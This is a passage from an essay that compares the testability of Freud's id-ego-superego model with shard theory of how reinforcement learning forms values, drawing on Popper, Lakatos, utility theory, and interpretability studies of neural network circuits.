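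Westen also surveyed 150 clinicians who described themselves as broadly psychoanalytic, and 86 replied. On average they endorsed each of the five propositions more strongly than any of five older Freudian claims, including the Oedipus complex. Westen remarked that such therapists no longer write much about ids and egos.

The evidence for unconscious feeling is good. Early in the twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and shook hands with a patient who couldn't form new memories. When they met again, she didn't recognize him, but she refused to shake his hand and couldn't explain why. In a later study, patients with brain damage that made them ignore the left side of what they saw looked at pictures of two houses, one with flames on its left side. They said the houses were the same, but preferred to live in the one that wasn't burning.

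Evidence also suggests that people's motives and attitudes can conflict. Russell Fazio and colleagues measured how quickly white participants recognized a word as good or bad just after seeing a black or a white face. Participants who recognized bad words faster after seeing black faces later seemed less friendly to a black experimenter who didn't know their scores. These scores didn't predict participants' stated opinions on racial issues. A questionnaire about race predicted those opinions but not the friendliness.

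Later research has weakened some of Westen's other evidence. Westen relied on experiments in which reading words such as "strive" made people work harder without realizing why, but psychologists have often failed to reproduce the results of experiments of that general kind. Westen also cited a trial in which women with advanced breast cancer who received group therapy lived an average of 18 months longer than those who did not, but later, larger trials did not confirm this benefit.

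Westen expected readers to object that none of this is distinctively Freudian, and called the objection "an impressive act of revisionist history". Behaviorists had denied for decades that unconscious processes cause anything, and by Westen's account, only psychologists in Freud's tradition insisted on unconscious thoughts, feelings and motives until the mid-1980s. This is a good argument for giving Freud credit, but the objection is also about whether the evidence supports his theory in particular. A Freudian would expect Claparède's patient to act as she did, but so would anyone who thinks a painful event can affect people who don't consciously remember it. By the odds formula, the handshake favors both views over the behaviorists' and hardly favors either over the other.

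Westen's most distinctive claim was that some things stay unconscious for a reason. Jonathan Shedler and colleagues studied people who reported good mental health but whose earliest memories showed signs of disturbance, according to raters. Under mild stress, their hearts reacted more than those of people who were healthy by both measures or people who admitted their distress. They also stammered and sighed more, yet said they were the least anxious. The result depends on how well the raters judged the memories, although the heart measurements are independent of any theory.

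Westen explained such cases largely by conditioning. Just as people learn to avoid something that hurt them, they can learn to turn their attention away from thoughts that bring shame or anxiety, because doing so brings relief. This explanation is close to shard theory's account of learning, and it doesn't require an ego that understands what it is hiding. The five propositions don't require three agencies either, since we would equally expect conflicting motives in a mind with two parts or twenty.

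### An analyst gives up the id

Charles Brenner, a training analyst in New York, reached a similar conclusion from inside psychoanalysis. In 1964 he and Jacob Arlow had published a book arguing that the structural model was better than Freud's older division of the mind by level of awareness. But in *The Mind as Conflict and Compromise Formation*, Brenner (1994) proposed dropping the id, ego and superego.

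Freud described the ego as logical and coherent, in contrast to the id, but Brenner could find no such part of the mind. He said the supposedly rational ego was built in the same way as a neurotic symptom. He thought every emotionally significant thought, mood and action is a compromise between childhood wishes, the distress attached to them, defenses and moral demands.

His other reason came from watching patients recover. He read the structural model as implying that a successful analysis ends the conflict behind a symptom. But he found the same conflicts still active in every patient who had clearly improved. The compromise had changed, and it now gave the person more pleasure and less suffering.

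Brenner replaced the id, ego and superego with a person who seeks pleasure and avoids displeasure. The displeasure comes from a few childhood calamities, such as losing a parent or losing a parent's love. It is anxiety if the calamity seems about to happen and misery if it seems to have happened already. Brenner treated the superego as another of these calamities, a parent's disapproval. He also dropped the list of defense mechanisms, because he believed any thought or action that reduces displeasure can serve as a defense.

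This defender of the model did change his mind after teaching it for decades, and he named an observation that had counted against it. But the observation was his own clinical judgment, and he ran no experiments. A critic could also ask how any patient could have shown him that a conflict had ended, if every thought that matters is by definition a compromise. The new theory is simpler, but in one respect it rules out less than Freud's did. If anything a person does can be a defense, it is hard to draw up the kind of finite list of signs that Hospers relied on.

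### Looking for the agencies in the brain

While Brenner was arguing against the agencies, some neuroscientists hoped to find them in the brain. In 2010 Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed that the ego's functions correspond to the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are more active at rest than during an outside task. On their account, this network restrains older emotional systems. When that restraint weakens, people should slip into what Freud called primary process, the loose and wishful thinking he found in dreams.

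They also connected Freud's mental energy with free energy, a quantity from Friston's theory of the brain. The theory describes the brain as constantly guessing what causes its sensations and reducing

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the sensory input and $p(s)$ is its probability under the brain's model, so the first term is large when the input is surprising. The second term measures how far the brain's guess $q(z)$ about the hidden causes $z$ is from the best guess its model allows. This term is never negative, so $F$ is always at least as large as the surprise.

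Unlike Freud's energy, $F$ has a definition, and a researcher who specifies the model can calculate it. But it measures a mismatch between guesses and sensations, and has no obvious connection to the strength of a son's anger. Friston has said that the free energy principle can't be falsified on its own, and that people can only test whether particular systems conform to it.

*The brain's default mode, our ego, and Freud* (Bownds, 2010) reproduces an abstract that supports the proposal by claiming that Freud's descriptions of primary process are consistent with dreaming sleep, early psychosis, the aura before some epileptic seizures, and the effects of hallucinogenic drugs. Freud already knew about dreams and psychosis when he wrote the descriptions, so part of this match existed from the start.

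Researchers have since tested some of what the proposal implies. Brain scans show that psilocybin and LSD disrupt coordination within the default mode network. In 2017 Rainer Kraehenmann and colleagues found that people on LSD scored higher on a measure of primary process thinking when they described guided mental images, unless they had first taken a drug that blocks one type of serotonin receptor. These results support a link between the drugs and dreamlike thought, but they are also consistent with a theory in which the network helps keep thinking organized and has nothing to do with an ego. *Psychoanalysis and Neuroscience*, a later review, matches the network to the ego because both seem to mediate between the inner and outer worlds, but much of the brain does that too.

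Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst, revised Freud more drastically in his 2013 paper *The Conscious Id*. *Entropy, Free Energy, and Symbolization* summarizes his view that consciousness begins as feeling, which depends on a system in the brainstem, and that the cortex only stabilizes what we perceive and think about. Solms identifies the brainstem's contribution with the id and the cortex's with the ego, so he concludes that the id is conscious and the ego is unconscious except for the consciousness it gets from the id.

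This view predicts that people who lose most of their cortex should still have feelings, and that a small injury in the right part of the brainstem should end consciousness altogether. Small brainstem injuries can indeed cause coma, and some children born with almost no cortex smile and cry at appropriate times. But observers can only infer from the children's behavior that they feel anything, and the brainstem might be necessary for consciousness without producing it.

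If Solms is right about the brainstem, Freud was wrong about the id, since he held that all of it is unconscious. Solms keeps Freud's names but swaps which part is conscious. If the division into id and ego can survive this swap, it doesn't tell us much about which of them is conscious.

Researchers still argue over whether brain research can support psychoanalysis, and Dall'Aglio (2024), in *Lacanian Reflections on the Neuropsychoanalysis Debate*, asks whether the argument will ever end. They also continue to test single claims, as Wolsink and colleagues did in a 2026 experiment, but the division into three seems never to have been tested directly against a rival division. To do so, researchers might look for brain injuries that remove the supposed functions of one agency and spare those of the other two. They might also measure many kinds of inner conflict in the same people and see whether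 the conflicts fall into three groups. Either study would first need an agreed list of what belongs to the id, the ego and the superego.

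## Can shard theory explain any behavior after the fact?

Freud's structural model has three parts, but shard theory doesn't specify how many shards a person has. A person can have any shard that past rewards could have produced, so someone who explains an act by shards has more to choose from than a Freudian does. If Popper's objection to Freud was good, it would seem to apply more strongly to shard theory.

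### The man at the water again

Suppose Popper's man pushes the child into the water. A shard theorist can say that the man has an anger shard, which grew because losing his temper used to get him what he wanted, and that something about the child activated it. If he jumps in to save the child instead, the theorist can say that he has a "protect others" shard, which grew because people thanked him for helping. Nearly everyone has gained something from both anger and kindness, so the theorist can attribute both shards to the man and wait to see what he does before saying which was stronger.

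At least four things are open to choice after the event.

| What the theorist can choose | If he pushes the child in | If he saves the child |
|---|---|---|
| Which shards he has | Anger, and perhaps a dislike of children | Protecting others, and perhaps a liking for praise |
| What activated them | The child's shouting was like the teasing he got at school | The child's fear was like his little brother's |
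| How strong they were | Anger was stronger | Protecting others was stronger |
| How their bids combined | The strongest shard took over | Several weaker shards together outweighed anger |

The strengths of shards are free parameters, just as strengths were for Freud. It is also hard to pin down what activated a shard. A shard influences decisions in situations like those in which reward strengthened it, but any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others. In CHAI's example of the friend's smile, credit assignment also generalizes the thoughts that led to the reward, so the resulting shard might respond to that one friend, to friends in general, or to anybody who smiles. Pope also allowed that a thought can activate a shard. An observer who sees a child in front of the man can't see that the child has made him think of his boss.

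The theorist can also decide how clever a shard is. David Udell, a member of Team Shard, described someone who turns down the most prestigious law school on offer because it would make them more of an egotist. In Udell's account, the person's other shards foresee that the school would keep rewarding the egotistical shard, and they block the plan while they still can. This is a sensible story about a real kind of decision, but if the person had accepted the offer, a shard for money or status would have explained that too.

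### What the theory leaves open

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who was not part of the group, set out nine theses of shard theory in December 2022. He sympathized with many of the intuitions behind it and praised its ambition. But he found no precise definition of a shard, and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards even when given a description of the agent. He didn't know how he would find one in a neural network or in himself. He also found no specific claims about the form of the bids, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids add up to an action.

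Shard theory's lack of a procedure for identifying shards matters more than its lack of a definition. Biologists studied genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, because they could count how many offspring inherited a trait, and different biologists counting the same peas would get about the same answer. Two shard theorists who watched the man at the water could list different shards and have no agreed way to tell which list was right.

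A small calculation shows how much depends on the way bids combine. Leon Lang, who wrote his own guide to the theory in 2023, described a version in which the bids of all the active shards add up and the totals determine the probability of each action. If $R$ is the total bid for rescuing the child and $A$ the total bid for pushing the child in, then

$$P(\text{rescue}) = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + e^{A}}$$

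With $R = 3$ and $A = 1$, the man has an 88% chance of attempting the rescue. With the values swapped, he has a 12% chance. Nobody has measured either number, so anyone can pick values that fit whatever he did.

Now suppose somebody had measured them, and the man has two shards in favor of rescue, each with strength 2, and an anger shard with strength 3. If the bids add up, $R$ is 4 and he has a 73% chance of attempting the rescue. Chan used a different toy rule, in which the agent follows one shard at a time and is more likely to follow a stronger one. Under that rule, his chance is 42%. If the strongest shard always wins, the chance is zero. So even with a complete list of shards and strengths, we couldn't predict what he would do without a rule for combining them.

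Other accounts of decision-making describe bidding more precisely. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet explains how a lamprey, an eel-like fish without jaws, decides between actions such as fleeing and building a nest. Each action has its own region in an outer part of the brain, which sends a signal to a deeper structure called the striatum. The striatum and nearby structures hold all the actions in check and release only the one with the strongest signal. This account specifies where the bids come from, where they go and what decides between them, so an experimenter can test it by recording from those places. One forum reader thought the resemblance made shard theory more likely to be right. The lamprey does show that a brain can work by competition, but this doesn't favor shard theory over Freud's theory, which also describes a mind that works by competition.

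Turner has used the phrase "free parameters" himself, though about something else. A critic had written that using shard theory to make AI safe would require "magic", meaning steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Turner suggested saying instead that the approach had many free parameters. These were choices about training, such as how complicated to make an agent's early surroundings. They are a practical difficulty but don't help anyone explain behavior after the fact, because an engineer has to settle them before training starts.

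### A theory or a name?

Lang concluded that he couldn't make any falsifiable predictions about a trained agent from the definition of a shard. In a policy network trained by something like REINFORCE, the training rule strengthens whatever computations led up to reward, so the network's learned computations are shards by definition. Whether the network goes left or right, it had a shard for going that way in that situation.

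He thought the definition worked better for people. Nobody knows for certain that human brains learn this way, so the claim that human values are shards could turn out to be wrong. This is awkward for the theory, because the definition is informative only about people, and most of the record of their rewards is lost.

Shard theorists can avoid this problem by making claims that go beyond the definition. Lang listed some of theirs, such as that most shards are inactive most of the time and that active shards don't interfere with each other. Either could be false of a particular network. Lang didn't know whether they were true, and thought people should look inside networks to find out instead of speculating. He advised readers to treat shard theory as a set of separate claims and judge each one by itself. The series on LessWrong supports this advice, since it includes posts about the genome,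 evolution and reward whose arguments hardly rely on the idea of a shard.

Lang also mentioned that Turner had doubts about the word "theory". In 2022 Turner commented on an essay by the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis, who had argued that Pope and Turner were building a language in which somebody might later state a theory. Anthis thought they could replace "shard" with "value" in their central post and lose very little. Turner replied that calling the present version "shard theory" "may have been a mistake", partly for the reasons Anthis gave, and that it was not yet at the stage of making precise predictions. Turner did think it made informal predictions, such as that an agent trained in mazes would learn several separate pulls rather than a single goal.

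Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was harsher. He wrote that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis, because it mostly restated what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics. Turner replied that he had always taken that assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules. He saw shard theory as being about how simple rules combine to produce intelligence.

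That would be a real difference if the theory described the linking in any detail. A commenter who liked shard theory more than Ngo did complained that it barely explains how the simple rules present at the start of training, such as going toward a diamond when one is nearby, turn into shards with beliefs and desires that negotiate with each other. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. The gap also gives the theory's users too much freedom, because they can treat a shard as a reflex when someone behaves stupidly and as a planner when the same person behaves cleverly.

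### What a person's history would add

In a comment on the founding post, a newcomer asked whether shard theory made any falsifiable predictions that an experiment could test. A proponent replied that they thought the best way to refute the theory was to disprove its assumptions about the brain. Testing the theory as a whole would be difficult, the proponent said, because a person's present shards should depend sensitively on that person's past rewards. Many arrangements of shards are possible given the right past, so the theory did not rule out "wide swaths of values or actions". The proponent added that it shouldn't rule them out, since people do have a wide range of values.

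The proponent's answer doesn't quite concede Popper's charge, though it sounds as if it does. Some people become monks and others become gangsters, so a theory that ruled out either would be false. Popper objected that Freud's theory allowed any act by a given person in a given situation. The proponent's answer implies that shard theory would rule out some of those acts if we knew the person's history well enough.

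In the notation of probability, what the theory offers is $P(b \mid h)$, the probability of a behavior $b$ given a history of rewards $h$. Someone who doesn't know the history has to average over all the histories the person might have had:

$$P(b) = \sum_h P(b \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose there are ten possible behaviors and ten equally likely histories. Each history gives a different behavior a probability of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other nine. If we know the history and the predicted behavior occurs, the theory gave it 9.5 times the probability that an even guess would have. If we don't know the history, every behavior has an average probability of 0.1, so the theory does no better than an even guess, whatever happens.

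If someone sees the man jump in and infers that he must have had the kind of past that produces rescuers, they have chosen the history to fit the act. Shard theory can be quite testable when an engineer applies it to an agent whose rewards were recorded, but it can be almost untestable for a stranger in the news, because we don't know his history.

Even when an agent's reward history is known, sensitivity to starting conditions makes its values harder to predict. Chan compared four small networks that had learned a kind of clock arithmetic from identical data with identical settings, but from different random starting weights. Each network represented numbers with a handful of frequencies, but the frequencies differed between networks, and one network used three while the others used four. These networks did not learn from reward, and the differences were in their inner workings rather than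 in anything like values. Still, a shard theorist who has the complete record of an agent's rewards may also need its starting weights, and there may be no quicker way to forecast the result than to run the training again.

### The lab coat and the chihuahua

The best direct answer to the charge is in a comment on Udell's overview of the theory. The commenter, also a proponent, argued that you can't say "a shard made me do it" about any behavior, because shards become active in situations like those in which reward strengthened them. Experimenters get people to obey cruel orders by using an authoritative man in a lab coat, not a dog or a bright blue painting. The commenter attributed this to shards for deference and for keeping up social relations, which grew strong in similar situations in the past. Shard theory therefore predicts that ordinary people are unlikely to become especially deferential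 around chihuahuas.

This is a fair reply to the claim that shard theory rules nothing out. Few people have ever gained anything by deferring to someone because a small dog was in the room. With that assumption added, the theory does imply that chihuahuas won't make people in general more obedient. As Duhem pointed out, most tests of a theory need an added assumption of this kind.

But every other theory of human behavior implies the same thing about chihuahuas, and so does common sense. The prediction isn't risky in Popper's sense, and by the odds formula its success doesn't favor any of these theories over the others.

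The lab coat example looks more promising, because the result of the obedience experiments did surprise people. The example presumably comes from the work of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale in the early 1960s. His volunteers believed they were giving another man increasingly strong electric shocks, and in the best-known version nearly two-thirds of them continued to the highest level because the experimenter told them to. Psychiatrists Milgram had asked beforehand expected about one person in a thousand to go that far.

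It is unclear that a shard theorist would have guessed better. The volunteers had long been rewarded both for obeying teachers and other authorities and for being gentle, and they had got into trouble when they hurt people. A man crying out in pain resembles the situations where they learned to stop at least as closely as a man in a lab coat resembles the situations where they learned to obey. Unless we know how strong each shard is, the theory fits two-thirds of volunteers obeying, and it would also have fitted one in a thousand. The comment describes the deference shards as the most influential because past rewards in similar situations strengthened them most. But its only evidence that they were stronger is that people obeyed, which had been known for about sixty years.

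A shard theorist could do better by predicting how obedience varies with history. For example, experimenters could give volunteers a series of puzzles and reward them for following advice from people with green badges but not from people with blue ones. They could then give the volunteers a different task, with no rewards and new advisers wearing the same two colors, and see whose instructions they follow. Shard theory clearly predicts that the volunteers will favor the advisers with green badges. Since the experimenters would assign the colors at random, nobody could adjust the volunteers' histories afterwards to fit the results. But Skinner would have made the same prediction, so to support shard theory in particular, the experiment would have to include a case where shard theory and ordinary conditioning predict different behavior.

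### Sunflowers

Pope and Turner anticipated the charge in their founding post. To show that the theory doesn't explain everything, they applied it to an invented shard that makes people timid around sunflowers. They looked for past rewards that could have produced such a shard and found none. They concluded that the shard doesn't exist, and that the theory restricts how we should expect people to behave.

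One reader was not convinced and began to construct the missing history, pointing out that sunflowers resemble other things people have found good, such as calm countryside, flowers in films, and places that are neither school nor work. Turner asked how a history like that would make anybody timid. The reader suggested that it might produce a shard for timidity toward nature, with sunflowers as a strong symbol of nature. This is rather weak, since it doesn't explain why pleasant things should make people timid. But the reader needed only a few sentences to get that far, for an effect that Pope and Turner had made up because it was absurd. If psychologists found that the effect was real, somebody would probably soon come up with a better explanation.

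*Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that help show what is wrong. First, a prediction must be concrete enough for evidence that people can actually collect to contradict it. Second, the prediction must follow from the hypothesis, so that if the prediction is false, the hypothesis is too. The paper responds to a complaint that dates to the 1970s, when the biologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolutionary explanations, mostly of traits in other animals, to Kipling's *Just So Stories*. Later critics made the same complaint about evolutionary psychology.

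The sunflower claim meets the first condition, because anyone can watch people near sunflowers, but it has more trouble with the second. Even if people turned out to be timid there, shard theory could still be true, because overlooked rewards might have produced the timidity. The comment about the lab coat is explicit that even a person's weird values must have some explanation in what that person learned during life. Such a claim is very hard to refute, because failing to find the explanation doesn't show that it isn't there. Freud's search for a woman behind the delusion of the lawyer's client had the same weakness.

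The remedy is to limit in advance what may count as an explanation. Costello and colleagues illustrate this with the old idea that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Stated this broadly, the idea can survive any experiment, because its defenders can always reply that the experimenter altered the animals in the wrong way. If they specify that offspring inherit changes caused by the surroundings, a single such change that the offspring don't inherit will contradict them. A shard theorist could similarly specify that a shard for deference forms only if deferring was rewarded within a certain period and in the presence of the same cue. That version might well be false, and evidence could show it.

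### The same charge against utility functions

Shard theorists sometimes answer that their main rival is no better off. Pope's remark that even a brick maximizes some utility function is literally true, and easy to show. Let $h$ be a complete record of everything an agent does and observes, and define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is the record of what happened} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

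If we can choose an agent's utility function after seeing what it did, we can count any action as the best one it could have taken. We can say a man maximizes his utility whether he pushes a child into the water or jumps in to save the child, by assigning him a different utility function in each case.

The trick works because expected utility theory requires consistent preferences over outcomes but doesn't specify what an outcome is. It may be a state of the world or an entire history of actions and observations. Turner has shown that when we assign utilities to such histories at random, the best course of action usually looks like random twitching. So if we know only that an agent maximizes some utility function over histories, we have no reason to expect one action more than another.

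Economists who use the theory don't allow themselves that much freedom. Suppose a shopper cares only about fruit and money. The shopper has a banana and pays a cent to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the banana. The shopper now has the same banana and three cents less. No utility function over fruit and money makes all three swaps worthwhile, so the restricted theory rules out this behavior. A defender can rescue the theory by supposing that the shopper enjoys swapping, much as someone could explain the hidden Oreos by the discomfort of resisting them, but then ought to look for other signs of that enjoyment.

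Some people who use utility theory accept that obligation. One forum writer used it to predict that living things don't waste resources, meaning they won't pass up more of something they need when they could get it without giving up anything else. If an organism seems to waste something, the writer expects the apparent waste to have a use that biologists haven't yet understood. The writer meant this as a further prediction, which fails if biologists investigate and find no such use. The astronomers studying Uranus made a similar kind of prediction, but they knew where to point the telescope. A biologist who hasn't found a use may not know when to stop looking for one.

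The comparison with utility theory therefore helps shard theory less than it seems to. It shows that a loose utility function is no better than a loose set of shards. But if both fit every possible behavior, no behavior can be evidence for shards over a fixed objective, including that of the person who hides the Oreos in Pope's example.

Shard theory can also account for the behavior its rival explains. Udell wrote that if a person's shards negotiated perfectly, the person would act roughly as if maximizing a single blended utility function. When shards negotiate badly, people may alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A shard theorist can thus explain both consistent and inconsistent behavior after the fact, unless there is a way to tell how well the shards negotiate without looking at the behavior.

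Udell's example of the drinker does suggest a fair way to test the two theories against each other. In his explanation, a coalition of other shards keeps the drinker away from alcohol, but the drinking shard takes over once alcohol comes into view. An experimenter could leave a bottle in sight on some evenings, chosen at random, and keep it in a cupboard on the others. The drinker would always know it was there. If the drinker's fixed objective involves only drink and health, seeing the bottle should make no difference, because it provides no new information. Shard theory predicts more drinking when the bottle is visible, so the two theories make different predictions in advance. But psychologists already know that the sight of a drink can bring on a craving, so shard theory's proponents could have looked up the answer before making the prediction.

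### Shard theory as a research program

Udell called shard theory a research program, and added that on general grounds it probably wouldn't work out. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, used the same term for a series of theories that should be judged together over time. He thought that scientists seldom abandon a theory because of one failed prediction, and that they are often right not to. Each research program has a core that its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The program is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these succeed. It is degenerating if the changes only explain facts that other people have already found.

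Costello and colleagues defend evolutionary psychology by dividing it into four levels, from natural selection at the top to particular predictions at the bottom. One could divide shard theory the same way, but its lower levels would contain much less.

| Level | Evolutionary psychology | Shard theory, as one might fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Natural selection shaped the mind | Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these become values |
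| Middle-level theory | Parental investment affects how animals choose mates | An account of how one kind of value forms, such as deference |
| Hypothesis | The sex that invests more in its offspring is choosier | People defer most in situations like those in which it paid off |
| Prediction | Where males invest more, males are choosier | Volunteers will follow green badges in a new task |

The prediction about males shows that theories at the lower levels can be tested. In most species females invest more in their young and are choosier about mates. Robert Trivers's theory of parental investment attributes the choosiness to the greater investment rather than to being female, so it predicts that the pattern will reverse wherever males invest more. It does reverse in Mormon crickets, in a shorebird called the red phalarope, and in some species of pipefish and seahorse. If it hadn't, that would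 have been strong evidence against the theory.

Costello and colleagues also list three hypotheses that they think the evidence has refuted: that women's preferences in men shift around ovulation, that men commit rape because they lack access to mates, and that male homosexuality evolved because gay men help their relatives raise children. People in the field proposed and tested these ideas.

This is good evidence that hypotheses in evolutionary psychology can fail. It doesn't show that the core can fail, and it isn't presented as showing that, since the protective belt is there to shield the core. If a few testable low-level hypotheses were enough to clear a program of the charge of unfalsifiability, they would clear psychoanalysis too. Freud's claim about paranoia was specific enough to be wrong, but refuting it would not refute his theory of the id, the ego and the superego.

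Evolutionary psychologists can reply that their core has strong support from outside psychology, in genetics and the fossil record. For an artificial network, the first half of shard theory's core just describes the training rule, but both halves are disputed for humans. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks evidence about inherited values already counts against both.

Lakatos judged a research program by whether changes to it produced new predictions that were later confirmed. Costello and colleagues give an example from research on how people compete for partners. Psychologists first supposed that spreading rumors about a rival's promiscuity would always work. Later they limited this to competition for long-term partners, and added that such rumors could make a woman more attractive to men who wanted a brief relationship. The added claim is new and slightly surprising, and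 it counts as progress if researchers then confirmed it in people whose answers had not suggested it.

We can ask the same about Pope's treatment of the salt-starved rats. He already knew how they had behaved when he proposed that the genome provides them with a predictor of salty tastes, so their behavior can't count as a success for the proposal. But the proposal also implies that a rat short of salt should head for other things it has learned are salty, and should still avoid a sprayer that has only ever given it bitter water. If shard theorists make predictions like these and some succeed, they have improved the theory, but if they stop once the theory fits the rats' behavior, the predictor is an ad hoc rescue.

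In its first months, shard theory produced many explanations and very few new predictions. This is common in a young research program and doesn't yet make it a degenerating one. Udell promised that later posts would record predictions before the experiments. Turner eventually stopped writing about the theory, partly because he felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across and partly because he hadn't yet confirmed by experiment that trained systems develop several shards for different situations. He decided to get results instead, and later wrote that he would not have attempted the maze experiments without shard theory.

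Costello and colleagues count this sort of guidance as a merit of a middle-level theory, separate from the strength of its evidence. Theories with little evidence can have this merit too. Freud's account of repression guided about sixty years of laboratory work, but Holmes found no controlled evidence for repression in any of it.

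## Which observations would count against shard theory?

The proponent who thought the best way to refute shard theory was by challenging its assumptions gave two examples. If the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, the reasoning in the founding post fails. If evolved modularity is broadly true, shards probably don't explain most of what people value. Evolved modularity is the view that the mind consists mostly of specialized parts that natural selection shaped for particular jobs, such as spotting cheats or choosing a mate.

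The assumption about reinforcement learning looks fairly safe. Brain cells that release dopamine respond to whether a reward is better or worse than the animal expected, which is the kind of signal reinforcement learning needs. Modularity is harder to settle. One forum writer cited experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part learned to process sight. The writer thought such evidence was decisive against evolved modularity, at least in the cortex. Another reader objected that the substitute regions never work as well as the originals, which suggests that the originals are partly specialized.

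Refuting one of Pope and Turner's assumptions would defeat their argument that shards will form, but shards might still form for some other reason. Similarly, physiologists could have refuted the account of neurons in Freud's 1895 Project without refuting repression, which he still believed in after he abandoned that account. The assumptions could also be true and the conclusion false, because a brain might learn from reward and end up with one tangled set of preferences that never separates into shards.

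Some invented numbers show how lopsided this kind of test is. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the assumptions, and thinks shards are 80% likely if the assumptions hold and 30% likely if they don't. Their confidence in shards is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

Confidence in shard theory would drop to 30% if researchers refuted its assumptions, but rise only to 80% if they proved them beyond doubt. Testing the assumptions would teach us even less about an artificial network, because its engineers already know that they trained it by reward, so a test has to look at what the training produced.

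### Separate circuits or one tangled circuit?

In 2022 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who found the idea of a shard confusing, restated it as a claim about neural networks. On his reading, training by reward builds several loosely connected circuits, each of which favors behavior that was rewarded in the past. Different situations activate different circuits, and the active ones compete to determine the action.

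The claim that circuits compete is weak on its own, because policy networks normally end by turning scores for the possible actions into probabilities that add up to one, so anything that favors one action works against the others. Shard theory could be false in its further claim that the circuits are separate and that each one is for a behavior.

Millidge described two alternatives. A network might have separate circuits for perception, each producing its own interpretation of the situation, and then take whatever action suits the result. Or it might be one big circuit, with every reward slightly changing all of it.

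Researchers could distinguish these by disabling parts of a network. Suppose an agent has learned to pick up coins and also to use them as landmarks when it looks for an exit.

| How the network is organized | What happens if researchers disable the part most responsible for picking up coins |
|---|---|
| Separate circuits for behaviors | It stops picking up coins but still uses them to find the exit |
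| Separate circuits for perception | It no longer recognizes coins, so it loses both abilities |
| One tangled circuit | It gets worse at everything |

The evidence was mixed when Millidge wrote. In the image-recognition network Inception, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and each detector depends on so many others that it is hard to isolate. In language models, researchers had isolated a few circuits with specific jobs, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Millidge knew of almost no studies of large networks trained by reward.

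The answer has since turned out to depend a lot on how researchers divide up the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five language models on six tasks, such as addition and science questions. The study tested whether the same circuit appears each time a model does a task, and whether disabling it hurts that task more than disabling another task's circuit does. A shard should pass both tests, since it should be active in one kind of situation and matter more there than elsewhere.

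When Li and Subramani divided the models into large components, the same ones kept appearing across examples. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, the components that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit. But these circuits were barely specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. When they looked at individual neurons instead, the circuits were more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but much less consistent, with a recurring share of only 3.9%.

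The two methods also found different circuits for the same task, and those circuits had less in common than the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks. If a shard theorist used these tools to look for shards, the results might depend more on the tool than on the behavior being studied.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives a somewhat more favorable picture because it found little overlap between the circuits for most pairs of language tasks. However, circuits for different grammar tasks could perform each other's tasks fairly well, even though they shared no more parts with each other than with circuits for other kinds of task. Counting shared parts is therefore a poor way to tell whether two circuits do the same thing.

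A network may also have separate circuits even if those circuits share neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, where one injury removes one ability and spares another, and a second injury does the reverse. They trained networks on eleven tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to judge which of two stimuli was stronger.

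Saha and colleagues disabled groups of neurons in networks whose neurons used one rule for turning input into output, and found a clear double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. In networks that used a different rule, the score was 0.00, but it rose to 0.47 when they instead disabled particular combinations of activity across many neurons. They tested these combinations on data they hadn't used to find them, so the separation wasn't just a product of the search.

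This helps the circuit reading, because a network that looks tangled may still be separable. It also makes the reading harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no separate neurons can look for separate combinations of neurons, and then for more flexible combinations. A shard theorist would have to say in advance when to stop searching. The experiment is also only an indirect test of shard theory, since these networks learned from correct answers instead of reward, and the two tasks never competed for control.

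Researchers have also begun the kind of study that Millidge found missing. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the inner workings of an agent trained with rewards to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent had no built-in planner, but it learned to form plans that predicted the later effects of its moves. When the researchers altered a plan inside the network, the agent's behavior changed.

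Pope and Turner had always described shards as influencing a choice between plans, so this finding fits shard theory about as well as it fits an agent with a single goal. It does count against reading shard theory as the claim that reward produces only reflexes. Since Sokoban has only one goal, the study couldn't show whether several motivations compete to shape a plan, which the maze experiments tested.

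### Does it matter what an agent learns first?

Chan's nine theses include three claims about how training produces values. The first is path dependence, meaning that an agent's values depend heavily on the course of its training. The second is that those values depend much less on the network's architecture, or built-in layout. The third is that engineers can reliably shape an agent's values by choosing what to reward and when.

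Nobody disputes that path dependence sometimes occurs. For example, an agent that always repeats the best thing it has tried, and expects nothing from anything it hasn't tried, will keep doing the first thing that earned it a reward. Shard theorists claim that values are strongly path dependent under almost all current methods of reinforcement learning. It would count against this claim if researchers trained many copies of an agent on the same tasks in different orders and the copies all pursued the same things in new situations.

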